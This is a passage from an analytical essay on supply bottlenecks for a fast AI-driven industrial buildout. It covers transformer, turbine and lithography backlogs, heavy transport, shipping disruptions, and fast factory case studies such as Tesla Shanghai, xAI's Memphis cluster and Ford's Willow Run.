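| Hitachi Energy, Virginia | $457 million | By 2028 |
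| Hitachi Energy, Mississippi | $528 million | 2029 |

Construction of the Mississippi plant was due to begin in late 2026, so it will take more than two years to produce anything. Extending an existing factory is often cheaper. Virginia Transformer expects a $40 million project to raise its output in Georgia by 70 percent. Prolec GE is spending $150 million in North Carolina to double its production of medium-sized transformers to 420 a year, according to Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova's Global Natural Gas Turbine Reservations and Order Backlog Grows*. That is about $714,000 for each transformer added to annual production, probably less than one sells for.

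Forecasts differ on whether this will be enough. The Johns Hopkins researchers expect a US shortfall of nearly 15 percent in 2030 if electricity demand grows quickly. Wood Mackenzie estimated a shortfall of 30 percent in 2025, but it used different methods, so the lower number for 2030 is not good evidence of improvement. Gordon expects the shortage to last through 2030.

### Gas turbines

A factory that cannot get a grid connection may want to generate its own power, but buyers also have to wait for gas turbines. GE Vernova (2026), the largest maker, had 116 gigawatts (GW) under contract in mid-2026, including slots that customers had reserved without yet placing a firm order. It expected its yearly output to reach 20 GW that autumn, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030.

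At 20 GW a year, the company would need almost six years to fill those contracts. If output rises steadily between its targets, it can deliver about 113 GW by the end of 2030 and the rest early in 2031. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) likewise reports deliveries stretching into 2031. It also reports that GE Vernova shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter, so reaching 5 GW a quarter was a large step.

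Siemens Energy had orders for 69 GW and expected to deliver 15 to 16 GW in its 2026 financial year. At that rate, the orders would take about four and a half years to fill, but the company quoted a wait of around three years, presumably because it is expanding and some customers want later delivery. A Mitsubishi Power executive put delivery times across the industry at five years in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026).

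GE Vernova's plan for 2026 to 2030 amounts to growth of 0.10 a year, which would make turbines a severe limit on an economy that relied on them. But the company was expanding faster in early 2025, when it was raising production from 48 turbines a year to between 70 and 80 by 2026, or growth of roughly 0.2 a year (Megaproject 2025). E&E News' *Data centers drive gas demand* reports that much of the increase came from existing factories, where the company had installed 325 new machines to automate the work. The slower plan therefore reflects how much GE Vernova wants to expand as well as how much it can.

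### Chip-making machines

ASML's most advanced chip-printing machines use extreme ultraviolet light. It sold 44 of them in 2024 and 48 in 2025, an increase of 9 percent. At the end of 2025 it had unfilled orders for all products worth €38.8 billion, or about 14 months of sales at that year's rate.

ASML's sales growth of 9 percent may understate how fast it could grow. In 2022 it planned to be able to make 90 of these machines a year by 2025 or 2026, but customers then ordered fewer than it expected. Reaching 90 would also have depended on the German company Zeiss, which makes all the mirrors and polishes them to within a fraction of a nanometre. ASML can increase its output only as fast as Zeiss can supply more mirrors.

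A chip company that needs ASML's machines can't turn to another maker, as a transformer buyer can. A rival to ASML would have to reproduce decades of engineering. More capable AI might shorten that work considerably, but the rival would still have to build and test its machines, and then persuade chipmakers to risk their production on them.

### Why makers hesitate to expand

Orders for capital goods depend mostly on how fast customers are growing, which makes demand extremely volatile. In a hypothetical example, a country has 1,000 transformers and replaces 3 percent of them each year.

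- If its fleet also grows by 3 percent a year, it orders 60 transformers: 30 replacements and 30 additions.
- If growth jumps to 30 percent, it orders 330. By the third year of the boom it orders about 560.
- If growth then returns to 3 percent, orders fall to about 130, although the country now has more than twice as many transformers as at the start.

An equipment maker that expanded to meet the boom would have to leave three-quarters of its capacity idle after it ended, even though none of its customers shrank. An expansion that takes three years might open just as orders collapse.

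Worldwide gas turbine orders reached about 89 GW in 2001, according to the blogger abhayterminal in *Gas turbines the unsung kingmakers*, and then crashed when the power companies placing them ran out of money. The US manufacturers General Electric, Westinghouse and McGraw Edison all left the transformer business. Virginia Transformer, which competed with them, attributes their exit to a lack of long-term vision, but weak demand is at least as likely a cause.

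Today's makers are cautious, as one would expect from this history. An analyst at BNP Paribas told Utility Dive that GE Vernova's expansion to 30 GW would depend on firm orders, and Mitsubishi's finance chief said that doubling capacity did not mean immediately seeking twice as many orders. *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* (Martucci, 2026) reports that GE Vernova's chief executive told investors in October 2026 that turbine orders and reservations had slowed. That is one quarter's news, but it would have alarmed a company that had already built capacity for 60 GW a year.

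Customers can reduce the risk to equipment makers by paying early. A deposit on a production slot partly protects the maker if the buyer cancels, and a long contract protects it more. A robot-building company that expected its own factory to pay for itself in a year could also afford to finance its supplier's expansion. Fear of a bust is therefore likely to slow the first few years of a boom more than the later ones, when makers have seen several years of rising orders and have profits to invest.

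### When the waits add up only once

Many of the companies that supply parts to equipment makers are busy too. Patel (2026), in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, reports two-year waits for bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current through a transformer's tank. GE Vernova agreed in October to pay $9 billion for Trench, a bushing maker. Owning a supplier can put a company at the front of the queue, but it doesn't increase the supplier's output unless someone also expands the plant. For turbines, Renewable Energy Industry finds the tightest shortage in the blades of the hottest section, which specialist foundries grow as single crystals of metal.

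Expanding one factory can depend on first expanding another, in a chain that can seem endless. In an example with invented numbers, a transformer maker that delivers 100 units a year wants to expand, but the toolmaker that supplies its ovens and winding machines has no spare capacity. The toolmaker needs 18 months to build a second workshop, which then finishes a set of machines every six months. Each set takes six months to install and equips a line that can make 50 transformers a year. A transformer takes 12 months from the start of production to delivery.

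| Month | What happens | Deliveries, at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Toolmaker starts its workshop | 100 |
| 18 | Workshop opens | 100 |
| 24 | First set of machines is ready | 100 |
| 30 | First new transformer line starts | 100 |
| 42 | Its transformers reach customers | 150 |
| 48 | Second line's transformers arrive | 200 |
| 60 | Fourth line's transformers arrive | 300 |

If the toolmaker had had room, the first extra transformers would have arrived in month 24. The lack of a workshop delays them by 18 months, to month 42. This delay isn't repeated, and deliveries then rise every six months, because the workshop exists and the later sets of machines are already on their way.

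If another supplier in the chain had to expand first, that would add another wait at the beginning. The chain ends at a firm that has spare capacity or can build what it needs with ordinary machines. A supplier's own expansion also uses little of what it makes. A factory that produces 420 transformers a year, for example, needs only a handful to run itself.

Growth in transformer deliveries then depends on whether the toolmaker keeps expanding. If it stops at one extra workshop, deliveries rise by 100 every year, reaching 200 in month 48, 400 in month 72 and 800 in month 120, so percentage growth slows. If it opens workshops at an increasing rate, starting each before the last is finished, deliveries can keep doubling.

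In a middle case, nothing prevents expansion but nobody expands until a queue appears. Each doubling of demand then sets off the whole sequence again, and customers wait at least 42 months for supply to catch up. Industry would double no faster than once every three and a half years, a growth rate of about 0.2 per year. Transformer makers have behaved roughly this way since 2019. Growth in this case is slow because of poor foresight rather than any physical limit, so better forecasts, long contracts and customers' deposits would all help.

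An 18-month delay still makes a large difference if growth is fast. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, an economy that starts 18 months late is 2.4 times smaller at every later date than it would have been, though it grows at the same rate. The growth rate stays low only if some necessary supplier cannot or will not keep up. Winding halls and steel mills are unlikely to hold growth back, because many firms know how to build them. The supply of mirrors for ASML's machines is more likely to, at least until someone else learns to make them.

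### Moving the heaviest pieces

Finished equipment still has to reach the site. Most of it fits in shipping containers. The parts of an ASML machine fill about 40, which travel on three cargo planes and 20 trucks. Large transformers are harder to move because they weigh 100 to 400 tonnes even without their oil. Industry Today reports that Virginia Transformer's staff ask, before they start, whether the bridge to a customer's plant can bear the weight.

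Before moving a very heavy load, the haulier surveys the route, measuring every bend, overhead wire, sign and bridge. State engineers check whether each bridge can carry the load and may require a detour or temporary supports. The haulier needs a permit from every state on the route. On the day of the move, utility crews lift or disconnect wires, and police close the road.

Intel's chip plant near Columbus, Ohio, needed nearly 20 such deliveries. In June 2024 a haulier moved one of the heaviest, a "cold box" for the equipment that separates air into nitrogen and other gases. It weighed 916,000 pounds (415 tonnes) and was 280 feet long, 23 feet tall and 20 feet wide. At the ordinary US limit of 20,000 pounds an axle, it would need 46 axles. The cold box came up the Ohio River by barge and then took nine days to travel about 150 miles by road.

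A nine-day trip matters little in a project that lasts years, and the planning happened while Intel was building. Intel later postponed the start of production to 2030 or 2031, so the cold box was never on the critical path. But a route can limit how many loads get through. If the road could take only one such load at a time, it could carry about 40 a year. Crews can stagger loads to fit in more, but residents would not tolerate permanent road closures, and a region building a hundred plants would need wider roads or a canal.

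Railways can carry some transformers on Schnabel cars, wagons built in two halves that hold the load between them as the middle of the vehicle. North America had only about 30 of these cars in the early 2010s. Building more would be easier than building the transformers they carry, but tunnels and bridges on the line would still limit the size of the load.

### Ships, ports and the Strait of Hormuz

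Many of these machines come from overseas. Imports make up most of the US supply of transformers, according to Gordon, and the largest units travel on heavy-lift ships with their own cranes. The voyage from Busan, South Korea, to Los Angeles is about 5,200 nautical miles and takes 15 or 16 days at 14 knots. Even a five-week voyage slows growth only slightly. By Binder's method for construction lags, a five-week delay in an economy growing at 0.59 a year raises a machine's effective cost by about 6 percent.

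Ports are a greater concern because their capacity is limited. In 2021 Los Angeles and Long Beach handled just under a fifth more containers than in 2019, and by the following January more than 100 ships were waiting offshore, some for longer than they had taken to cross the Pacific. The queue disappeared during 2022 as importers used other ports and ordered less. An economy that doubled every two years would need port capacity to grow by far more than a fifth in that time, though much of the economy's growth could be in goods made close to where firms use them.

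Blocked sea routes can also delay deliveries. In late 2023, attacks in the Red Sea drove container lines away from the Suez Canal, and ships between Asia and Europe went around Africa instead, which added roughly ten days. Ships can reach ports inside the Persian Gulf only through the Strait of Hormuz, so its closure in February 2026 cut off those ports' normal trade.

The strait's closure caused the sulphur shortage that threatened copper producers. Qatar's helium, about 30 percent of the world's supply, also usually leaves through the strait, and chipmakers use helium to cool wafers and find leaks. Gulf smelters make about 8 percent of the world's aluminium, and several import their raw material through the strait. The Gulf also supplies a large share of the world's oil and gas, so the closure affected the cost of moving goods even on routes far from the strait.

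Inbound deliveries suffer too, because Jebel Ali in Dubai, the region's largest container port, lies inside the strait. Cargo for the Emirates can land at Fujairah or Khor Fakkan on the outer coast and continue by truck, but these ports are much smaller. This weakens the argument that some willing host will always build the factories. Abu Dhabi has the energy and the will to build a vast AI campus, but a war started by others can interrupt the delivery of transformers for it.

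### What AI and robots could speed up

Design is probably the easiest step to shorten. Virginia Transformer already feeds its three-dimensional drawings into a milling machine that cuts custom insulating parts without further instructions, so a new shape costs little extra at that stage. AI that could produce and check a complete design in hours would reduce the disadvantage of giving each buyer a custom design. It could also redesign a unit around whatever steel and bushings were available, and it could look for unused production slots at smaller factories, which is roughly the service Tarver sells.

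Robots that could wind coils would relieve the shortage of skilled workers and let factories run overnight. GE Vernova's new machines are some evidence for this, because they raised output without a new plant. They are weaker evidence for transformers, where the handwork is more delicate and every unit differs.

Drying is harder to speed up. Water has to diffuse out through the insulation, and the time this takes rises with the square of the thickness, so a board twice as thick takes about four times as long. More heat speeds drying, but too much damages the paper. Your Electrical Guide describes drying with hot kerosene vapour as faster than the older methods. A manufacturer can also increase output by buying more ovens. Drying and testing therefore set a minimum time for each transformer but do not limit how many a factory can make in a year.

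Self-driving trucks could move ordinary freight around the clock, and AI could compare thousands of routes before anyone surveyed one, but neither would increase the weight that bridges can carry. Ships can go faster, but their fuel use per mile rises with roughly the square of their speed, so cutting a 16-day crossing to 8 days would take about four times the fuel.

Cheap labour could help most with heavy loads by letting manufacturers ship equipment in smaller pieces. They ship large pieces whole partly because assembly on site is slow and costly. Japanese firms already divide some transformers into sections for sites that heavy trucks cannot reach, then reassemble them there in dust-free enclosures. If robots did the work, more buyers could choose this method. They would still have to keep the insulation dry and bring high-voltage test equipment to the site, because a factory test cannot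 detect mistakes made in reassembly.

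## What the fastest factory projects show

Companies with plenty of money and a supportive government can sometimes avoid most of these waits. The usual examples are Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, the first data centre of Elon Musk's AI company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee, and Ford's wartime bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan. How fast each project appears depends on which dates are counted as its start and finish.

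| Project | Work starts | First output | Time to first output | Time to roughly the planned output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Shanghai | January 2019 | October 2019 | 9 to 10 months | About 17 months |
| xAI, Memphis | About May 2024, by Musk's count | By September 2024 | About 4 months | About 4 months |
| Ford, Willow Run | April 1941 | September 1942 | 17 months | Nearly 3 years |

### Tesla in Shanghai

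Tesla's Shanghai plant got its electricity supply in 168 days, a figure many people mistake for the time it took to build the plant. *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the mistake and treats about six months as best practice for a large factory. According to Yicai Global's *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory Powers Up*, the 168 working days ran from the formal application for a 220-kilovolt connection until power began to flow on 17 October 2019. Monika (2019), in *Tesla's Gigafactory 3 in Shanghai enters construction spurt*, gives the same account. Both articles rely on Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, so they count as one source.

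The mistake goes back to the first reports. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019) said at the top that Tesla had gone from permits to a finished plant in 168 working days, but later in the article that count ended when the electricity came on. It also described the period as about six months, but 168 working days is nearly eight months. Counting back 168 working days from October puts the permit application in about February 2019, after Tesla had broken ground.

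These are the dates for the factory itself.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2018 | Tesla wins a 50-year lease on the land |
| 29 December 2018 | Its construction permit takes effect |
| 7 January 2019 | Groundbreaking |
| 19 August 2019 | The first phase passes inspection |
| 17 October 2019 | High-voltage power arrives |
| By 23 October 2019 | Tesla is making complete cars on a trial basis |
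| 30 December 2019 | The first 15 cars go to employees |

Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) gives ten months as the time from groundbreaking to being ready for production. Using ten months instead of six in Binder's growth model lengthens the doubling time by only about two weeks. His headline rate already assumes slower construction than this, so the error affects only his forecast for robot crews, which now looks more ambitious.

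Ten months is still very fast for a car plant, and Tesla had a lot of help. The site was a muddy plot, but the authorities had already acquired the land by compulsory purchase. Caixin Global's *Tesla Charges Into China* (2019) reports that the city formed a task force and that regulators aimed to cut approvals from a typical 15 months to five. Chinese banks competed to lend the money. China had required foreign carmakers to share ownership with a local partner, but it relaxed this rule in time for Tesla to own the whole plant.

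Officials also inspected the plant in stages. In July 2019 the local government set up a group so that inspections would finish when construction did, and Tesla received its first acceptance certificate within three days of applying, according to Global Times' *Tesla's Gigafactory in Shanghai receives first comprehensive acceptance certificate* (2019). The state-run newspaper was praising the local government, but the dates agree with other reports. Tesla made its trial cars before it had the final manufacturing licence it needed to raise output or deliver cars.

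The electricity connection was also fast. It took about half the average time for projects of its size, even though it needed 55 kilometres of cable and nearly 17 kilometres of new ducts. Caixin Global's *Tesla's China Plant Is Hooked Up to State Grid Power Supply* (2019) reports that State Grid, the utility, initially supplied only an eighth of the power the finished plant would need. Tesla could start production without waiting for the rest.

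Tesla also already knew how to make the car. It had struggled for two years to get Model 3 production working in California, and it built a simpler version of that line in Shanghai at about 65 percent lower cost per unit of capacity. When the first cars left the plant, only about 30 percent of their parts came from China (Fortune's *Tesla Just Delivered Its First China-Built Cars in Shanghai* (2019)). Tesla shipped in many of the others from the United States, so it did not have to wait for a Chinese supply chain to develop.

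By the end of 2019 Tesla's Shanghai plant was making more than 1,000 cars a week, about a third of its initial capacity of 150,000 a year. In June 2020, despite a COVID-19 shutdown that winter, Tesla sold about 15,000 cars built there, more than the 12,500 a month that capacity implies. Reaching full output took less time than building the plant.

### xAI in Memphis

In September 2024 Musk announced that xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia AI chips, had come online. "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days," he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2024). Nvidia also gives 122 days, and says training began 19 days after the first rack of computers arrived.

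Musk did not say when the 122 days began. Counting back 122 days from his announcement gives early May, but Fortune reports that xAI chose the site only in June. Musk said on 22 July that training was under way, so part of the system was running well before his end date. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a newsletter article, dates the purchase of the site to December 2023 and says work began long before the public announcement in June. This is a single unconfirmed account. Even if the true time was six or eight months, it was short for a data centre of this size.

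xAI did not have to put up a building. It moved into a closed factory where Electrolux had made ovens, which already had walls, a roof, roads, and gas and water connections. Its main shortage was electricity. The newsletter puts the original grid supply at 8 megawatts, which the utility raised to 50, while 100,000 chips and their cooling need around 150.

To make up the difference, xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. Buyers wait years for large turbines but can rent small mobile ones. xAI treated the turbines as temporary equipment that did not need an air permit for the first year. Environmental groups disputed this, and local residents objected to more pollution in an already heavily polluted area. In May 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines on the site, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub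 At Record Speed*. In July Shelby County granted a permit for 15 (Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility gets halfway*).

The permit arrived ten months after Musk announced that the cluster was running. If xAI had waited for it before using the turbines, the project would have taken well over a year instead of 122 days, unless the grid could have supplied the power sooner. If the turbines legally needed a permit from the start, which is disputed, much of xAI's speed came from not waiting for one.

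xAI put the power plant for its next Memphis data centre a few miles away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Regulators there let it run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit, according to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2*. In March 2026 the state's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines. This fits Binder's expectation that builders will find a willing host.

A data centre can start up faster than a car factory because its most expensive equipment arrives finished and technicians only have to connect and test it. This is how xAI could begin training 19 days after the first rack arrived. A carmaker has to tune hundreds of machines to work together, train people to run them, and keep thousands of different parts arriving. A data centre also produces nothing that could be used in the next one. Work on the building, cooling and power supply is much the same for both,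 so that experience carries over to factories. It suggests that a company can fit out an existing shell within months if it can find one, and that the electricity supply is then likely to determine the opening date.

### Ford at Willow Run

Willow Run is a better guide to how long a complicated factory takes to reach full output. In January 1941 Charles Sorensen, Ford's production chief, visited Consolidated Aircraft in San Diego, which was building B-24 bombers largely by hand. He proposed making them on an assembly line at one an hour. Crews started clearing land that spring and broke ground in April. By autumn, some were installing machines while others were still putting up the rest of the building.

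The main building was largely finished by early 1942, but the first bomber made entirely by Ford came out that September, and the plant completed only 56 aircraft by the end of the year. It reached full production, at Sorensen's rate, in early 1944, about two years after the building was largely finished. Construction had taken about half that time.

Ford had many of the same advantages as Tesla. Henry Ford already owned much of the land, the federal government paid for the plant, and the Army had ordered the aircraft. The United States did not yet have a national environmental review law. As a defence project, the plant had priority for steel and machine tools.

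Ford's Willow Run bomber plant also started with a proven design, but the design did not suit mass production. Ford's engineers had to redraw Consolidated's plans before toolmakers could make thousands of dies and fixtures. The Army kept changing the aircraft as it learned from combat, and each change could make finished tools useless. Production became smoother after the Army agreed to keep the design fixed for long runs and modify the finished bombers elsewhere.

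Workers were the other great difficulty. The plant employed about 42,000 people at its peak, many of them new to factory work, in a rural area with few homes. Ford and local landowners fought a federal plan to build a town for them, and the government settled for a much smaller scheme. Many workers lived in trailers or drove long distances on rationed petrol and tyres, and large numbers quit. Robots would have removed most of this problem. The Army would still have changed the design, but AI could have redrawn the parts and reprogrammed the machines more quickly.

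Tesla's ramp-up in Shanghai was much shorter because it copied a production line that already worked. Builders who copy existing factories are therefore likely to have ramp-ups closer to Tesla's, while those making a new product are likely to have ramp-ups closer to Ford's. An industrial boom would need both kinds of factory, since there are few working humanoid robot factories to copy.

### From one project to a thousand

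These projects are good evidence of how fast crews can do the physical work. Official support for a factory in Shanghai does not make its concrete set faster, so if crews can build and equip a car plant there in ten months, the work on foundations, steel and assembly lines does not inherently require three years.

The fastest projects are much weaker evidence of how long everyone's factories would take, because each set its record partly by going to the front of a queue. Suppose an inspection office handles ten factories one after another and takes a month for each. The owners wait between one and ten months, or 5.5 on average. If the office moves the last factory to the front, that owner waits one month instead of ten, while the other nine each wait a month longer. The average is still 5.5 months, so the country gains nothing overall, even though a newspaper could truthfully report that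 the office had cut an approval from ten months to one.

Musk said in 2025 that xAI had rented about a quarter of all the mobile cooling capacity in the United States. Four such projects at once would have used up the country's supply. In June 2024 CNBC reported that Musk had told Nvidia to send xAI and his social network X thousands of AI chips reserved for Tesla. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to install them yet. If so, the switch put to use chips that would have sat idle, and it didn't delay Tesla. But xAI could make the switch only because Musk ran both companies.

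The number of empty factories is limited too. Memphis had a suitable one near a power station, with a gas supply. The next hundred companies would find worse buildings, and eventually they would have to build their own. Shanghai could give Tesla a task force, but it would have to hire many more officials to give one to every company.

The famous cases are the fastest of many, and Epoch AI's map of large AI data centres gives a better idea of the usual range. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that these data centres take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI measures from when land clearing or construction becomes visible or appears in permits to the first sign of live electrical load. These projects also have rich owners in a hurry, yet most take several times as long as Musk's 122 days.

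The war offers some evidence that a whole country can build quickly. Between 1940 and 1945 the US government's Defense Plant Corporation financed roughly 2,300 projects, including Willow Run. Many opened within a year or two, even though they competed for the same steel and machine tools. The government freed resources for them by stopping the production of civilian cars, restricting other building and, from 1943, rationing metal among military programmes. So thousands of fast projects can run at once, but other users have to give up resources until suppliers expand. An automated economy that reinvested most of its output would divert resources from other uses in much the same way.

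### Whether repetition makes everyone faster

Moving one project up the queue does not help the others, but better methods can. A design that one company has tested can save time on every later site, and a city that learns how to inspect a car plant in stages can save time on the next one. Robots working at night would add working hours without taking crews from other projects.

Encouragingly, Tesla's second Shanghai plant started production faster than its first. It made its first product nine months after Tesla acquired the land, compared with 12 months for the car plant, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla Shanghai Megafactory officially goes into operation* (2025). The new plant makes Megapacks, batteries the size of shipping containers that store power for the grid. Tesla and the local authorities agreed the deal in only a month, and the construction permit came ten days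 before the plant broke ground in May 2024 (Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla energy storage plant breaks ground* (2024)).

Experience explains some of the three-month difference. Local officials designed the whole construction plan for the company and reviewed every step. But the battery plant is simpler than the car plant and cost 1.45 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the 16 billion for the car plant's first phase, so it would probably have taken less time to build even without that experience.

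Shanghai has also extended some of its methods to other builders. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Housing and Urban-Rural Development (2024) describes "piling first", in which a builder gets a separate permit to start the foundations, as already in general use. Its notice also lets certain major projects with deep excavations put in their retaining walls before they have a planning permit. This is an improvement for the whole city, because starting one project's foundations early does not delay another builder. It still favours projects on the government's list.

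Tesla's other plants show how much location matters. Near Berlin, it took about two years to go from clearing land in early 2020 to beginning deliveries in March 2022. In Texas, it took about 17 months to go from starting construction in July 2020 to making cars in late 2021. Both plants came after Shanghai, and Tesla had the same incentive to hurry. In Germany, it built at its own risk under a series of provisional permits and received final approval only in March 2022, after most of the factory was ready. A court also stopped it from felling trees for several days in 2020.

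The comparison is imperfect because the later plants were larger, made a different model and opened during a pandemic. But Tesla took twice as long to build in Germany as in China, which suggests that repetition alone does not cut building times. TSMC's second fab in Arizona also took at least as long as its first, though weak demand was probably the main reason.

xAI did get faster on a single site. It needed about 92 days to double the Memphis cluster, compared with 122 for the first half, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*. That is a quarter less time for about the same number of chips. The building, the contractors and the designs were already in place, which is exactly how repetition should help. It would help less on a new site in a new town. For its second site, also in an existing building, xAI needed six months to reach 200 megawatts of capacity, while SemiAnalysis,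 as Bisnow reports, puts large clusters built by other companies at around 15 months.

### Robots and prefabrication on building sites

Results from 2025 and 2026 show that machines can greatly shorten individual jobs, but they have affected factory opening dates less because the jobs that follow still take as long as before.

The clearest case is a small railway station in Japan. The construction company Serendix spent about a week at a factory printing the concrete parts of a new building for Hatsushima station and reinforcing them with steel. One night in March 2025, workers assembled the parts with a crane in less than six hours, between the last train and the first train of the morning. The builders estimated that ordinary construction would have taken more than two months. But the station did not open until July, because it still needed its interior, ticket machines and card readers.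 The method greatly shortened work on the structure but did not speed up the fitting-out. The building was also only about the size of a garden shed, so the six-hour assembly time does not scale to a factory.

In Holstebro, Denmark, builders used a large concrete printer on site to make the walls of 36 student flats in six buildings. The first building took several weeks to print and the last took five days, a gain that came from repetition within a single project. Roofs, windows, wiring and interiors still had to follow. When the printing ended in late 2025, the builders expected students to move in during the summer of 2026. Printing the last building's walls faster would have barely changed that date.

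Solar farms suit robots better because crews repeat one task thousands of times on open ground. Luminous, an American company, tested a panel-mounting robot at a solar farm in Victoria, Australia, and reported that it worked up to 3.5 times as fast as a manual crew. In July 2025 the Australian government's renewable energy agency agreed to help pay for five of the robots at a larger farm. The 3.5 figure is the company's best rate rather than a project average, and it covers only panel mounting. The farm still has to wait for its transformer and grid connection.

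Excavation comes earlier in a project, and every later stage depends on it. In late 2025, self-driving excavators from the start-up Bedrock Robotics, working under human supervision, loaded about 65,000 cubic yards of earth into dump trucks on the site of a planned American factory. The trial is good evidence that such machines can do useful work on an ordinary site, but we can't tell from the amount of earth moved how much time they saved.

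Prefabrication could speed up factory construction more than any single robot, because workers can assemble pipe racks or electrical rooms elsewhere while crews are still laying the foundations. For example, xAI's computers arrived in Memphis as complete, tested racks, with most of the wiring already finished. But prefabrication requires engineers to settle the design earlier. Chipmakers who are still choosing their machines while the building goes up would lose some of that freedom, and a late change could mean scrapping finished sections, as happened with Ford's tools.

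Tesla's Shanghai schedule suggests that faster construction alone would not have opened the factory much sooner. If robots had halved the seven months from groundbreaking to the first inspection, the buildings would have been ready in late April 2019 instead of August. But the high-voltage line still would not have come on until 17 October, a few days before Tesla reported that it was making trial cars. Technicians could have used the extra months to install machines on temporary power, but full production would have needed the line. To open much sooner, Tesla would have had to apply for electricity before breaking ground, or State Grid would have had to lay the cables even faster than its record.
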